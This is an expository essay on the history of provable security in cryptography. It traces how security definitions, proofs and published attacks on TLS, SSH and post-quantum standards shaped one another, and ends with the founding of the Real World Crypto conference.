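D(K, N, A, C) = M, or ⊥

Here K is the key, M is the message, and A is the associated data, such as a header, which the scheme authenticates but doesn't encrypt. N is a nonce, a value that the sender never repeats under one key. It can be a counter, so the scheme needs no random bits after generating the key. The symbol ⊥ means that the receiver rejects the ciphertext, so decryption now includes detecting tampering.

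In the game that defines security, the adversary has access to two boxes, one for encryption and one for decryption, which are either both real or both fake. The real boxes run the scheme under a secret key. The fake encryption box returns random bits of the right length, and the fake decryption box always returns ⊥. The adversary has to tell which pair it has, and its advantage measures how well it does, as in the left-or-right game.

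Two rules prevent trivial wins. The adversary may not repeat a nonce when encrypting, and it may not ask for the decryption of a ciphertext it got from the encryption box with the same nonce and header. Without the second rule, it could submit that ciphertext for decryption and check whether it got the original message back.

A single number now measures both confidentiality and authenticity. If ciphertexts reveal something about messages, the adversary can tell the ciphertexts from random bits. An adversary that can forge a ciphertext can also tell the real decryption box from the fake one, because the real box returns a message where the fake one returns ⊥.

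The definition allows only one kind of refusal, so, as with OAEP, it does not cover software that reveals which check failed. But AEAD schemes give programmers fewer chances to make that mistake. GCM, the most common one, encrypts in counter mode, which needs no padding, and computes its tag on the ciphertext.

GCM loses most of its security if a nonce repeats, and in 2016 Hanno Böck and colleagues found 184 web servers that repeated nonces. TLS 1.2 had let the sender choose part of the nonce. TLS 1.3 derives the nonce from the record's sequence number, so the programmer no longer chooses any of it.

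Rogaway attributes AEAD's success partly to its speed and partly to how much easier it is to use correctly. Theorists could have kept treating secrecy and authenticity separately without any mathematical problem, but they changed the definition because they had seen how people misused the tools.

### Waiting for a working attack

TLS 1.2 offered AEAD as an option in 2008, but the main implementations were slow to support the new version. In the meantime researchers and hackers produced a run of attacks on weaknesses that somebody had usually described long before. These are some of the cases in van der Merwe's account:

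| Weakness | Early warning | Practical attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable initialisation vectors in CBC mode | Rogaway, 1995 | BEAST, 2011 | 16 years |
| Mixing messages from different key exchanges | Wagner and Schneier, 1996 | Logjam, 2015 | 19 years |
| Compression that reveals secrets through message length | Kelsey, 2002 | CRIME, 2012 | 10 years |
| Timing of the padding check | TLS 1.1 itself, 2006 | Lucky 13, 2013 | 7 years |

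BEAST exploited a problem that Rogaway had raised with the IPsec group. In TLS 1.0 the last ciphertext block of one record served as the initialisation vector, V, of the next, so an attacker knew V in advance. Suppose she wants to test a guess G for the plaintext of a ciphertext block C, and B is the ciphertext block before C. She gets the browser to send V ⊕ B ⊕ G as the first block of the next record. CBC mode XORs that with V and encrypts B ⊕ G, so the result equals C exactly when her guess is right. If she lines up the blocks so that only one byte is unknown, she needs at most 256 guesses for each byte.

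Predictable initialisation vectors make the left-or-right game easy to win, and in 1997 Bellare and colleagues had proved CBC mode secure only with random ones. The working group still adopted predictable vectors for TLS 1.0 in 1999. It corrected the mistake in TLS 1.1, five years before the BEAST attack, but this did not help anyone still using TLS 1.0, which about 90% of surveyed sites still supported in February 2018.

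Many sites responded to BEAST by switching to RC4, a stream cipher that avoids the problems of CBC mode. But researchers had known for years that RC4's output is not quite random. By 2013 an attack could recover a secret sent about 2³⁴ times. Van der Merwe and her colleagues reduced that number to between 2²⁶ and 2²⁸ for passwords. About three-quarters of surveyed sites still accepted RC4 in February 2015, and the IETF withdrew its approval the next month.

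Van der Merwe and her supervisor, Paterson, describe this process as "design, release, break, patch". They observe that the TLS community seemed to need a working attack before it would deal with a weakness. Researchers gained the most attention by publishing attacks on a protocol already in wide use.

TLS 1.2 has three kinds of handshake: one to start a session, one to renegotiate its settings and one to resume it later. In 2009 an attack exploited the lack of a link between a first handshake and a renegotiation, and the working group added the link. In 2014 the Triple Handshake attack brought the problem back by combining all three kinds. Several papers had already proved parts of the handshake secure, but no analysis had fully covered how the three kinds interacted.

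### A protocol built to be analysed

The working group began TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014. Its members wanted to remove the known weaknesses and make the protocol faster. Google had designed its own protocol, QUIC Crypto, which let a returning browser send data immediately, while TLS 1.2 needed two round trips to the server before a browser could send data on a first visit.

The early drafts removed compression, RC4, CBC mode and the RSA key exchange that had made Bleichenbacher's attack possible. Only AEAD schemes could now protect records. The group also changed the protocol, most clearly its handling of keys, to make it easier to analyse.

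In TLS 1.2, the last handshake messages used the same keys as the data that followed. Bellare and Rogaway's definition rules out using a session key during the handshake, so TLS 1.2 was insecure by that definition, however strong its primitives. In 2012, Tibor Jager and colleagues avoided this problem with a new definition that covered key exchange and encryption together. For TLS 1.3, the working group separated the keys so that researchers could again use the more familiar kind of definition.

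With OPTLS, too, researchers and the working group influenced each other. Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee designed the protocol as a possible core for TLS 1.3 and analysed it in detail, and the group built much of it into draft 7. But OPTLS relied on each server having a certificate for a long-term Diffie-Hellman key (a kind used for agreeing on secrets), and few servers had one. The group first planned to let servers sign such a key with their ordinary signing keys. An attacker who gained access to a server's signing function just once could then have signed their own key and impersonated the server for a long time. So the group required a new signature in every handshake, which is slower but limits the damage.

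In February 2016, just before draft 12, the Internet Society held a workshop called "TLS Ready or Not?" (TRON), where researchers presented their analyses to the working group. They had two main approaches. One was the proof by reduction, which gives strong results about the cryptography but usually covers only part of a protocol. The other was the symbolic model, which treats encryption and signatures as ideal black boxes and uses a program to search for sequences of messages that break a stated property. Bellare and Rogaway had objected to the black boxes in the logic that people used to analyse Kerberos. Symbolic tools still can't detect a weak cipher, but they can check far more combinations of messages than a person can.

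Most security proofs are about a simplified description of a protocol, not the code that implements it. The miTLS project narrowed this gap by writing a version of TLS 1.2 and its predecessors that worked with ordinary browsers, and proving security properties of its source code. This work also led the team to the Triple Handshake attack. Members of the project won one of the first Levchin Prizes in 2016.

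### Impersonating a client

Cremers, Horvat, van der Merwe and colleagues presented one of the results at TRON. They used Tamarin, a program that starts from a violation, such as an adversary learning a key, and works backwards to check whether any number of sessions could lead to it. They found that draft 10 met its main goals. They then added a feature that the working group was considering for draft 11 and found an attack. The feature let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the handshake, including in a resumed session.

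Alice is a client, Bob is a server, and Charlie is a dishonest server that Alice has reason to visit.

1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie separately connects to Bob. Each pair agrees on a key for resuming later. Bob gives Charlie a label for their key, and Charlie gives Alice the same label for hers.
2. Alice resumes her session with Charlie and sends a random number with the label. Charlie copies both into his own resumed session with Bob, then passes Bob's random number back to Alice. The keys still differ, but the two sessions now have the same labels and random numbers.
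3. Charlie asks Bob for something that only Alice may have. Bob asks for proof of identity, and Charlie passes the request on to Alice. She signs a hash of the handshake messages in her session with Charlie. The hash is the same in Bob's session, so Charlie forwards her signature, and Bob believes that he is talking to Alice.

The hash left out the Finished messages, which each side computes from the key. In draft 11 the signature covers the server's Finished message. The two sessions have different keys, so their Finished messages differ, and Bob would reject Alice's signature.

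The working group was already considering several versions of the feature, including the one that stops the attack, so the Tamarin analysis was not the sole cause of this change. But the group's members told the researchers that they hadn't known about the attack or realised that the stronger link was strictly necessary. A separate proof by reduction of draft 10 did not reveal the problem, presumably because the feature was not yet part of the draft.

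A large change to the draft could make an analysis out of date within months, and van der Merwe and her colleagues had to build a substantially new model for draft 21. They used it to confirm that the draft met most of its goals, but also found that a client and a server could disagree about whether the client had proved its identity. Others found a way to replay the data that a returning client sends immediately. TLS 1.3 doesn't claim to prevent such replays, so the working group added warnings.

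### Why the working group accepted this

Van der Merwe gives four reasons for the change: better tools, the threat of practical attacks, researchers who had become interested in TLS, and more open discussion with them. She says that before the attacks of 2009 to 2012, few people thought attacks on TLS were practical enough to need an urgent response. She took part in the work she describes, so she may be inclined to see it as a success, but the record largely supports her.

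The tools only partly explain why TLS came to be analysed before its release. The engineers had Rogaway's 1995 warning in writing and could understand it without Tamarin. Tools mattered more for problems like the Triple Handshake, where there were too many combinations to check by hand.

Timing and competition probably mattered as much. Because of QUIC, the working group had a reason to redesign the handshake whether or not anyone had attacked it. Browsers and servers would need new code anyway, so removing an old scheme or separating two keys added little work. The same was true when SET adopted OAEP. Researchers also lost nothing by helping early, since leading conferences accepted their papers on the drafts, and most of those papers reported favourable results.

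### NIST names its definitions

In 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, went further and published its security definitions before it had any schemes to standardise. A large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie-Hellman, so NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements.

In its call, NIST asked for security against chosen-ciphertext attack for general-purpose encryption and key establishment. Many candidates were key encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs), in which the sender uses a public key to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that carries it. In the chosen-ciphertext game for KEMs, the adversary sees a ciphertext and a string, and must tell whether the string is the secret in that ciphertext or an unrelated random one. The adversary can request the decryption of any other ciphertext, and NIST assumed up to 2⁶⁴ such requests. NIST accepted a weaker definition for keys used only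 once. For signatures, it required that an adversary who has seen signatures on messages of its choice still can't sign a new message.

NIST also stated how hard an attack should be. In its lowest security category, an attack had to take at least as much computation as searching for a 128-bit AES key. ISO had once required only that banking algorithms be secure enough for their purpose, without saying what that meant.

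The call did not require a proof, though NIST would take proofs into account where they existed. NIST used the definitions to specify what it would count as an attack. It knew exactly what it wanted, and it chose from definitions that theorists had already been using for many years.

In 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, its main standard for key establishment. When ML-KEM receives an invalid ciphertext, it returns a random-looking secret instead of an error. TLS servers had been supposed to do the same since 1999 as a patch against Bleichenbacher's attack, but ML-KEM included this behaviour in the scheme itself.

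A security definition doesn't guarantee that the underlying problem is hard. SIKE, a candidate that had survived three rounds of review, was broken in 2022 by Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, whose attack took about an hour on a single processor core. Many engineers therefore prefer a hybrid, which runs an older key exchange alongside ML-KEM and combines the two secrets.

### Deciding what needs a proof

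Once TLS 1.3 was finished, the researchers moved on, but companies kept proposing extensions. Each one could undermine a proof that assumed the original protocol. In January 2024 the working group finished its final review, or "last call", of an extension that lets TLS combine certificates with a key the two sides already share. Several members objected that nobody had formally analysed it, and the group had no policy on what needed analysis. In *Proposal*, Connolly (2024), one of the group's chairs, suggested a panel of volunteer experts. She hoped that "free" research questions would attract them.

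The result was the Formal Analysis Triage Team, or FATT. According to the IETF's *TLS FATT*, the team may advise that a change needs no further analysis, that an existing proof can be updated on paper, or that a formal model should be built with a particular tool. It deliberates in private, and it can't block anything because its advice is only one input to the working group's decision. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2024-tls-02* (2024) record that the working group would consult the team after adopting a draft and again before the last call.

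*Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) describes how this has worked from an analyst's perspective. The extension that started the discussion went through with a small change and no formal analysis. Analysis of another proposal, which would let a machine prove during the handshake what software it is running, revealed vulnerabilities, and the IETF created a separate working group for the problem. Sardar complains that a draft's authors can talk to the team but other members can't. He also asks authors to state what the adversary can do and what the extension should achieve, and he would count any ambiguity in these statements as an attack. Here the demand for precise definitions comes from someone who needs them to begin a proof.

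The largest argument has been about Connolly's draft for using ML-KEM in TLS without an older key exchange beside it. A last call in November 2025 ended without consensus to publish the draft as it stood. Sardar counted about 25 opponents at a later last call and formally asked the chairs for a FATT review. He stated the security property of each design: a hybrid is secure unless both ML-KEM and the older exchange are broken, while ML-KEM alone is secure unless ML-KEM is broken.

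Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argues for publishing the document. It would be informational, and the official registry would mark the method as not recommended. It would just give people who had already chosen ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it.

In June 2026 Kobeissi, a researcher outside the team, supplied an analysis. *FATT Chance* (Kobeissi, 2026) addresses the point that the existing symbolic proofs of TLS 1.3 rely on a symmetry of Diffie-Hellman, in which each side combines its own secret with the other's public value and both get the same result. ML-KEM has no such symmetry, because one side creates a key pair and the other encrypts to it, so the old proofs no longer applied. On the group's mailing list, Sardar endorsed another member's summary of the results. Within the symbolic model, key exchange with a KEM is secure in TLS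 1.3, and a hybrid fails only if both parts fail at once. An adversary who breaks the key exchange can also defeat the handshake's authentication as well as its secrecy.

The same summary included the objection that an adversary with a large quantum computer can break the older exchange, so a hybrid then depends on ML-KEM just as the other design does. Sardar replied that how much such a computer could break is still disputed.

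Formal methods could settle only part of the quarrel, though Sardar had hoped they would end it. Kobeissi's analysis shows what follows if ML-KEM fails, but not how likely that is or whether the added safety of a hybrid outweighs its drawbacks. Participants also disagreed about procedure. Andrew Lee wanted the group to require formal analysis before it recommends anything, while Sardar wanted it to follow its existing FATT process, without making members write a whole draft to justify asking for a review. The group held another last call, which ran until 8 July 2026 and drew a complaint about the chairs' April declaration of consensus to publish. The draft has since gone to an IETF-wide last call.

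## What does a security proof tell someone who deploys the scheme?

Kobeissi's analysis settled only part of the dispute over ML-KEM. SSH is a good case for judging how much a proof can settle for the people who run the software, because one group of researchers proved several versions of it secure and another group then broke one of them.

SSH (Secure Shell) lets people log in to a distant computer and work on it. After a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys, they exchange data in packets. Each packet holds a four-byte length, the data and some random padding. The sender encrypts all of this and adds a MAC computed on the unencrypted packet and a sequence number. SSH encrypts even the length so that an eavesdropper can't easily see where each packet ends.

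### Repairing SSH with a proof

SSH originally used CBC mode with the last ciphertext block of one packet as the initialisation vector of the next, the same mistake that BEAST later exploited in TLS. Wei Dai pointed this out in February 2002. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) proposed several repairs that needed little change to existing software, and proved that the repaired versions were secure.

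They first had to extend the usual chosen-ciphertext game. An SSH receiver counts packets, so it should reject even a genuine packet that arrives out of order. The new game therefore lets the encryption and decryption oracles keep state between packets. One version that met the new definition kept CBC mode but used a fresh random initialisation vector and random padding for each packet. Another used counter mode.

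In a draft for the IETF, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) told implementers that the encryption in a modified SSH would "provably resist" chosen-ciphertext and other attacks. The IETF published counter mode for SSH a few months later. Engineers had a popular protocol with a known flaw, and theorists had given them an exact definition of security and an easy fix that met it.

### Counting bytes until the server disconnects

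*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) showed how to read parts of an encrypted session. The attacker can record traffic and insert data into the connection, but doesn't need to know or choose any of the plaintext.

Suppose she wants the text P behind a ciphertext block C, and B is the ciphertext block that came before C. In CBC mode, P = B ⊕ D(C). She waits for a quiet moment and sends C to the server as though it began a new packet. The server uses the last ciphertext block it received, V, as the initialisation vector and computes

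X = V ⊕ D(C)

Combining the two formulas gives

P = B ⊕ V ⊕ X

The attacker has seen B and V, so each bit of X she learns gives her the corresponding bit of P. The server reads the first 32 bits of X as the length of the new packet, and it can't check the tag until a packet of that length has arrived. She sends random blocks one at a time. When the server has all the bytes it expects, it finds that the tag is wrong and disconnects. She counts the bytes she sent to work out the length, which gives her 32 bits of P.

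Against a server that accepted any length, this would always work, though she would have to send about two gigabytes on average. OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH software, was fussier. It rejected lengths above 2¹⁸ bytes with an error message. If a length passed that test but did not fit a whole number of cipher blocks, OpenSSH closed the connection without a message. These checks determine the attacker's chances when the cipher has 128-bit blocks:

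- A random 32-bit length is small enough only if its first 14 bits are all zero, which happens with probability about 2⁻¹⁴, or one in 16,384. The attacker can tell from the missing error message, and she then knows 14 bits of P.
- To fit a whole number of blocks as well, the last four bits must have one particular value. The probability falls to about 2⁻¹⁸, or one in 262,144. The server then waits for more data, and she can count her way to all 32 bits.

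The security notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, repeats the 2⁻¹⁸ figure, which was calculated, not observed. When Albrecht and colleagues altered their test server so that about one attempt in four passed the length check, they recovered 32 bits reliably. Against an unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. Since they tested each step separately, there is little reason to doubt the figure.

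A failed attempt ends the connection, and each attempt has only one chance in 262,144 of succeeding. But some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password in the same place every time. An attacker who carefully chooses when to attack can then recover 32 bits, or four characters, within about 16,400 connections (2¹⁴ + 2⁴).

OpenSSH's developers complained in their advisory that the first public report lacked the technical detail they needed to assess the impact properly. The complaint was reasonable, since they had to decide how urgently to act.

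### What the model left out

The CBC version with random initialisation vectors had a proof, and it was broken too. An attacker who chooses both messages in the left-or-right game can win every time, which gives her an advantage of 1. She starts a block inside the left message with an impossible packet length and the corresponding block of the right message with a plausible one. She then sends that block's ciphertext as the start of a new packet, with the preceding ciphertext block as its initialisation vector. The server disconnects at once if the left message was encrypted and waits for more data if the right one was.

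The theorem was still correct about the scheme as modelled. In the 2002 model, the decryption box receives a whole ciphertext and returns either a message or a single failure symbol. A real server receives data in pieces and decrypts the first piece to learn how much more to wait for. The model had no length field and no way to deliver part of a packet. Bellare and his co-authors knew that decryption could fail for several reasons, but they gave the adversary the same error for all of them, as the definitions behind OAEP and AEAD did.

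Reporting every error in the same way would not have stopped the attack, since the attacker can still see whether the server is waiting for more data. Encrypting first and computing the tag on the ciphertext, the order Krawczyk had found safe with any secure encryption scheme, would not have stopped it either. As long as the length is encrypted, the receiver must decrypt it before it can find the tag.

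Counter mode resisted the attack because its decryption depends on a block's position in the stream, so a ciphertext block resent later decrypts to something unrelated to its original text. A British government advisory recommended switching to counter mode, and OpenSSH began to prefer it. Engineers could switch quickly because Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, who published the 2002 proof, had already helped to standardise it. Anyone who had followed their advice and chosen counter mode was safe from this attack, although their proof did not establish this.

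Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, supplied the grounds. Their decryption box accepts fragments of any length and stores them in a buffer. It decrypts the first block as soon as that block is complete, reads the length, and either returns an error or waits. It also returns different errors for a bad length, a bad tag and bad padding, so the adversary sees what an attacker on the network sees. They proved that for SSH in counter mode, with up to 2³² messages in each direction,

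advantage ≤ 2 × (chance of forging the MAC) + 2 × (insecurity of the cipher) + 4 × (insecurity of the tagging function)

Here "insecurity" means the best advantage an attacker can have in telling the function from a random one. The reduction loses very little security because the multipliers are small constants. To make the model realistic, however, Paterson and Watson had to include OpenSSH's own length checks, and they acknowledge that the result is specific to OpenSSH.

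### Deleting the first packet

Thirteen years later, *Terrapin* showed that an attacker could delete messages from the start of an SSH session without either side noticing. *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026) traces the attack to two features of the design. The server's signature covers only part of the handshake, and SSH, unlike TLS, doesn't reset the sequence numbers to zero when encryption begins.

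Suppose the server has sent two handshake messages, so its own counter and the client's counter for incoming messages both stand at 2.

1. The attacker inserts an IGNORE message, which SSH software is supposed to discard. Nothing is encrypted yet, so the client accepts it and moves its counter to 3.
2. The server announces that encryption is starting. Its counter goes to 3, and the client's goes to 4.
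3. The server sends its first encrypted packet with number 3. The attacker deletes it.
4. The server sends the next packet with number 4, which is the number the client expects. The tag is correct, and the client accepts it.

Every encrypted packet the client receives is genuine, but one is missing. The missing packet is often the server's list of optional extensions, so the attacker can turn off some of them, including security features. *Terrapin Attack* (2023) demonstrates this downgrade and describes attacks on particular software that can leave a client in the wrong session.

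Terrapin is consistent with the 2010 theorem. In SSH's counter mode, the cipher tracks its position in the stream separately from the sequence number, so if a packet were deleted, everything after it would decrypt to nonsense and fail the check. The attack works against newer options such as ChaCha20-Poly1305, which track position only by the sequence number. Paterson and Watson's model also starts after the key exchange, when the two sides' sequence numbers are supposed to match. Proofs about the handshake's keys and the encrypted packets can therefore both be correct without covering a sequence number that carries over from one stage to the other.

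### The critics' case

In the mid-2000s, Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes began publishing objections to provable security in a series of papers whose titles begin "Another Look". They think cryptographers oversell proofs, but they do not oppose using them.

They complain that researchers write for conference deadlines, referees are short of time, and proofs that influenced practice turn out to be wrong, as the one for OAEP did. They also complain that a theorem may assume that a contrived problem is hard when nobody has studied it, and that sometimes this assumption is little more than a restatement of the claim that the scheme is secure.

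They also respond to Bellare and Rogaway's argument that a clear goal lets designers leave out useless features. They argue that a feature the proof doesn't need may be protecting users against an attack the model doesn't include. The SSH length checks, for example, played no part in the 2002 proof, but without them the 2009 attack would have succeeded every time.

Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to stop using the term "provable security". Bellare sometimes calls the field "reductionist security" instead, and Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, prefers to speak of a security reduction. Even Goldreich, the fiercest opponent of Koblitz and Menezes, thinks "provable" adds nothing, because a scientist who can't establish that a system is secure should call its security a conjecture. The term is still used, and it sounds stronger to a customer than any of these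 cryptographers intends.

### When a reduction guarantees almost nothing

The most practical objection concerns loose reductions. Suppose anyone who breaks a scheme in time T can use the reduction to solve the underlying problem in time f(T). The reduction is tight if f(T) is about the same as T. Damgård gives f(T) = T² as an example of a loose one.

Take a scheme based on RSA, with keys for which the best known attack takes 2⁸⁰ steps. With the tight reduction, breaking the scheme must take about 2⁸⁰ steps too, unless somebody finds a better attack on RSA. With the loose one, all that follows is

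T² ≥ 2⁸⁰, so T ≥ 2⁴⁰

A computer that performs a billion steps a second completes 2⁴⁰ steps in about 18 minutes. The theorem is true, but this figure is useless to a deployer who needs protection for longer than that.

Longer keys help slowly. The table uses NIST's usual estimates of how hard RSA is to break.

| RSA key length | Steps to break RSA | Steps guaranteed when f(T) = T² |
|---|---|---|
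| 1,024 bits | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁴⁰ |
| 2,048 bits | 2¹¹² | 2⁵⁶ |
| 3,072 bits | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 7,680 bits | 2¹⁹² | 2⁹⁶ |

With a 2,048-bit key, long common on the web, the proof guarantees that an attack takes at least 2⁵⁶ steps, which is the number of possible DES keys. To guarantee 2⁸⁰ steps, the deployer would need a key of around 5,000 bits, which would make RSA decryption roughly a hundred times slower than with a 1,024-bit key. Koblitz and Menezes object that designers often publish a loose reduction and then recommend the short keys that a tight one would justify.

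Damgård replies that a loose reduction doesn't prove that longer keys are necessary, because somebody may yet find a tight one. He also thinks that even a loose reduction rules out shortcuts, meaning attacks that get around the hard problem instead of solving it. Bleichenbacher's attack on the old RSA padding, the worst attack on web encryption of the 1990s, was a shortcut, since it didn't help reverse RSA in general. It took about 2²⁰ steps, counting each query as a step. If the padding had had even this loose reduction, the attack would have led to a way of breaking RSA in about 2⁴⁰ steps, which nobody believes exists. Such a reduction would therefore have ruled out the attack, though it is nearly useless for choosing a key length.

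Looseness sometimes reflects a real weakness. Most definitions concern a single key, but an attacker may be satisfied with breaking any user's key. If a million users each have their own key, the simplest reduction guesses which key the attacker will break, and the guarantee becomes a million times weaker. An attack can match this loss. With 80-bit MAC keys, the attacker collects each user's tag on the same message and then tries keys until one produces any of the tags. This takes about 2⁶⁰ attempts on average, instead of about 2⁸⁰. Bond's attack on the IBM 4758 gained its speed in the same way.

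### The program nobody can find

In 2012 Koblitz and Menezes examined Bellare's second proof for HMAC, published in 2006. The proof assumes only that the compression function behaves like a random function, and does not need collision resistance. The dispute was over how to quantify that assumption.

Concrete definitions measure an adversary's running time but not the time needed to find that adversary, so one that exists mathematically counts even if nobody could ever write it down. Cryptographers call such adversaries non-uniform.

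If a compression function has 128-bit keys, the first bit of its output on a fixed input will be 1 for about half of the 2¹²⁸ keys, but almost certainly not exactly half. As with a long series of coin tosses, the count will typically miss the midpoint by around 2⁶³. Suppose one tiny program answers "real" when the bit is 1, and another answers "real" when it is 0. One of them has an advantage of about 2⁻⁶⁵, but someone would have to count over all 2¹²⁸ keys to find out which.

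An advantage of 2⁻⁶⁵ is about 2⁶³ times the advantage of roughly 2⁻¹²⁸ that an equally short program could achieve by guessing a key. Bellare's bound for HMAC includes a term of roughly *mq*²ε, where *q* is the number of messages, *m* is their length in blocks, and ε is the best advantage of a very fast program against the compression function. For short messages, the bound gives a guarantee up to about 2⁶⁴ messages if ε is 2⁻¹²⁸, but only up to about 2³², or four billion, if ε is 2⁻⁶⁵.

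Bellare could not simply exclude programs that nobody can find, because his own proof relied on one. The adversary in that proof has the two messages most likely to collide built into it, but Bellare did not explain how anyone would find them. Koblitz and Menezes concluded that the result had little practical value.

The theorem was correct, and the argument didn't give anyone a better attack on HMAC. The objection was to using one meaning of "adversary" in the proof and another when estimating ε. Peter Gaži, Krzysztof Pietrzak and Michal Rybár removed that difficulty in 2014 with a simpler proof whose adversary can be constructed. Koblitz and Menezes, who had complained about faulty proofs, had also offered a replacement proof, but the bound they claimed was again precise enough for an error to be found, and Pietrzak found an attack that contradicted it.

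### Goldreich's answer

Goldreich calls the critique "reactionary" and argues that rigorous analysis is more necessary in cryptography than in any other discipline, because cryptographic schemes face adversaries. An engineer who builds a bridge can study ordinary loads and weather, but an attacker looks for conditions the designer did not expect, and acts after the design is finished. The designer's intuition is therefore a poor guide, since the intuition that matters is the attacker's.

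Although every theorem rests on some assumption, Goldreich argues that proving a scheme secure is better than just assuming it is, because people can judge some assumptions better than others. For example, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined this goal, they doubted that anyone could achieve it for hard problems. Researchers later proved that it can be achieved if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most people find believable. A reduction like this gives people good reason to believe something they would have rejected on intuition.

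Both arguments are good, but neither would have protected SSH. Goldreich holds that the only justifiable assumptions about an adversary concern its computing power. The 2002 model made no unreasonable assumption about computing power, but it wrongly assumed that the server decrypts all at once and reveals only one kind of failure. Goldreich does ask practitioners to state their goals and assumptions clearly, and says that applying theory takes judgement. Practitioners need that judgement to check whether the model matches the program's behaviour, because a proof doesn't establish that.

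Deployers also sometimes have to decide without a proof. Damgård describes an attacker who records all the encrypted traffic on a network, then breaks into one computer after another, choosing each target after reading what the last one held. For ordinary public-key encryption, nobody had managed to prove from the usual assumptions that she learns only the messages sent to the computers she has broken into, though this seems obvious. A special kind of encryption allows a proof, but it needs extra messages between sender and receiver and new keys for every message. Practitioners use the ordinary kind, and Damgård sees nothing wrong with that as long as they know they are taking a risk.

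### Using a proof

Bellare's own list of what proofs don't cover includes attacks that measure timing or power use, requirements that fail to capture what users need, and faulty code. Power analysis works on devices such as smart cards, whose power use varies slightly with the secret data they process. Theorists can add some of these leaks to a model, but a proof in the ordinary model does not cover them. Lucky 13 exploited timing, and Netscape's guessable secrets came from bad code. Kerberos's problem was more basic, because nobody had written down its requirements.

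For a deployer, a proof therefore guarantees that an attack needs at least the resources stated in the theorem, provided that the software reveals no more than the definition allows and the primitive is as strong as people think. An engineer can check much of this without following the proof. She can put the system's own key length, number of users and volume of data into the bound to see whether it still guarantees a useful level of security. She can also compare what the model lets the adversary send and see with what the real program allows. Comparing OpenSSH with the 2002 model takes no advanced mathematics, yet nobody published an attack based on the differences for seven years.

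The same comparison helps explain why failed models have often led to better definitions. After the 2009 attack, Paterson and Watson could identify what the model lacked and add it. Rogaway and his colleagues similarly turned common misuses of encryption into the definition of AEAD. The old RSA padding had no model to correct, so engineers could only keep patching servers.

Someone has to correct the model, however, and for SSH two of the researchers who had attacked it did so on their own initiative. A more realistic model also covers fewer programs. Anyone who changes OpenSSH's length checks, or writes an SSH server with different ones, has to work out whether the 2010 proof still applies.

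## How did Real World Crypto bring theorists and engineers together?

Kenny Paterson was one of the two researchers who helped break SSH and then built a better model of it. In 2012 he and Nigel Smart started a meeting where people who prove things about cryptography could talk to people who build it. The meeting became Real World Crypto (RWC).

### What the main conferences rewarded

Cryptographers publish much of their best work at conferences, and their careers depend partly on which ones accept it. The best known is CRYPTO, which has met in Santa Barbara since 1981. Kudelski Security's 2017 blog post *On crypto conferences* says CRYPTO is for cryptographers whose job is to publish papers rather than to secure things. It classes about half a dozen of that year's 72 papers as clearly about practice. Kudelski Security was sponsoring Real World Crypto at the time, so this isn't a neutral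 judgement, but anyone can repeat the count.

A protocol like TLS is a poor fit for such a conference. Referees want something new, and TLS is years old and made mostly of familiar parts. A full analysis has to cover padding, compression, error messages and old versions, which makes the proof long, and much of that work doesn't help in analyzing other protocols. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs CRYPTO, has discussed the problem of submissions too long for referees to check in time, some with the proof of the main claim in supplementary material (IACR minutes, 2025). Researchers who wanted to publish on TLS often proved something about a simplified part of it.

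Paterson described an example of useful work that referees did not want in an interview with Nick Sullivan, head of research at the Internet company Cloudflare (Sullivan 2022, in *Master of (Computer) Science*). Paterson and his colleagues had studied how cryptographic libraries test whether a number is prime, and they found problems in almost every library. The usual test relies on random choices, but Apple's software made some of them in a fixed way, so an attacker could construct a number that passed without being prime. Part of the problem was that libraries required programmers to set too many parameters. Paterson and his student Jake Massimo designed a simpler interface, and OpenSSL adopted all their recommendations. But Paterson says a couple of conferences had rejected the paper for making "no scientific contribution" because it didn't contain a new primality test.

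Engineers had a matching complaint. *The Crypto Gardening Guide and Planting Tips*, as reposted by LinuxSecurity, blames poor communication for standards that contain homemade mechanisms with little or no analysis. Cryptographers often seemed unaware of the constraints a design must meet before anyone can deploy it. The guide lists "extremely uncool problems" that implementers had been solving for themselves.

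Theorists and engineers had places to meet before 2012. The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security and Fast Software Encryption both began in 1993. The ACM conference mixed cryptographers with people who study networks and operating systems, and Bellare and Rogaway presented the random oracle model there in its first year. Fast Software Encryption attracted people who design and attack ciphers. However, both published refereed papers, so an engineer with experience to report but no research result had little reason to submit.

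### Three days of talks

The first meeting was held at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, under the title "Is Cryptographic Theory Practically Relevant?" Serge Vaudenay, who had found the padding attack on TLS, gave the opening talk. He and his co-authors had estimated how much effort attacks on the cipher RC4 would take by assuming that certain quantities were independent. In experiments, the quantities behaved quite differently. He concluded that practice can be relevant to theory.

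The founders were academics with industry experience. Smart worked at Hewlett-Packard from 1997 to 2000, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Nigel Smart*. Paterson worked there in the same years, partly on international standards, according to the University of Cambridge's *TLS Security*. When the meetings began, he held a five-year fellowship on "Bridging Theory and Practice" from a British public research council. Companies sent speakers, and later sponsored and hosted meetings, but they don't seem to have started the series.

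Real World Crypto's stated aim was to strengthen the dialogue between cryptography researchers and the developers who implement cryptography in real systems (Royal Holloway, *Real World Crypto 2015*). The programme consists of talks, usually over three days. In 2013 there were 27, and roughly half the speakers came from companies or from projects such as Tor. Speakers did not have to present a theorem, and Langley's published notes for his talk, *Real World Crypto 2013*, list things that had gone wrong with secure web connections at Google and elsewhere. In 2016 any attendee could also speak for up to two minutes.

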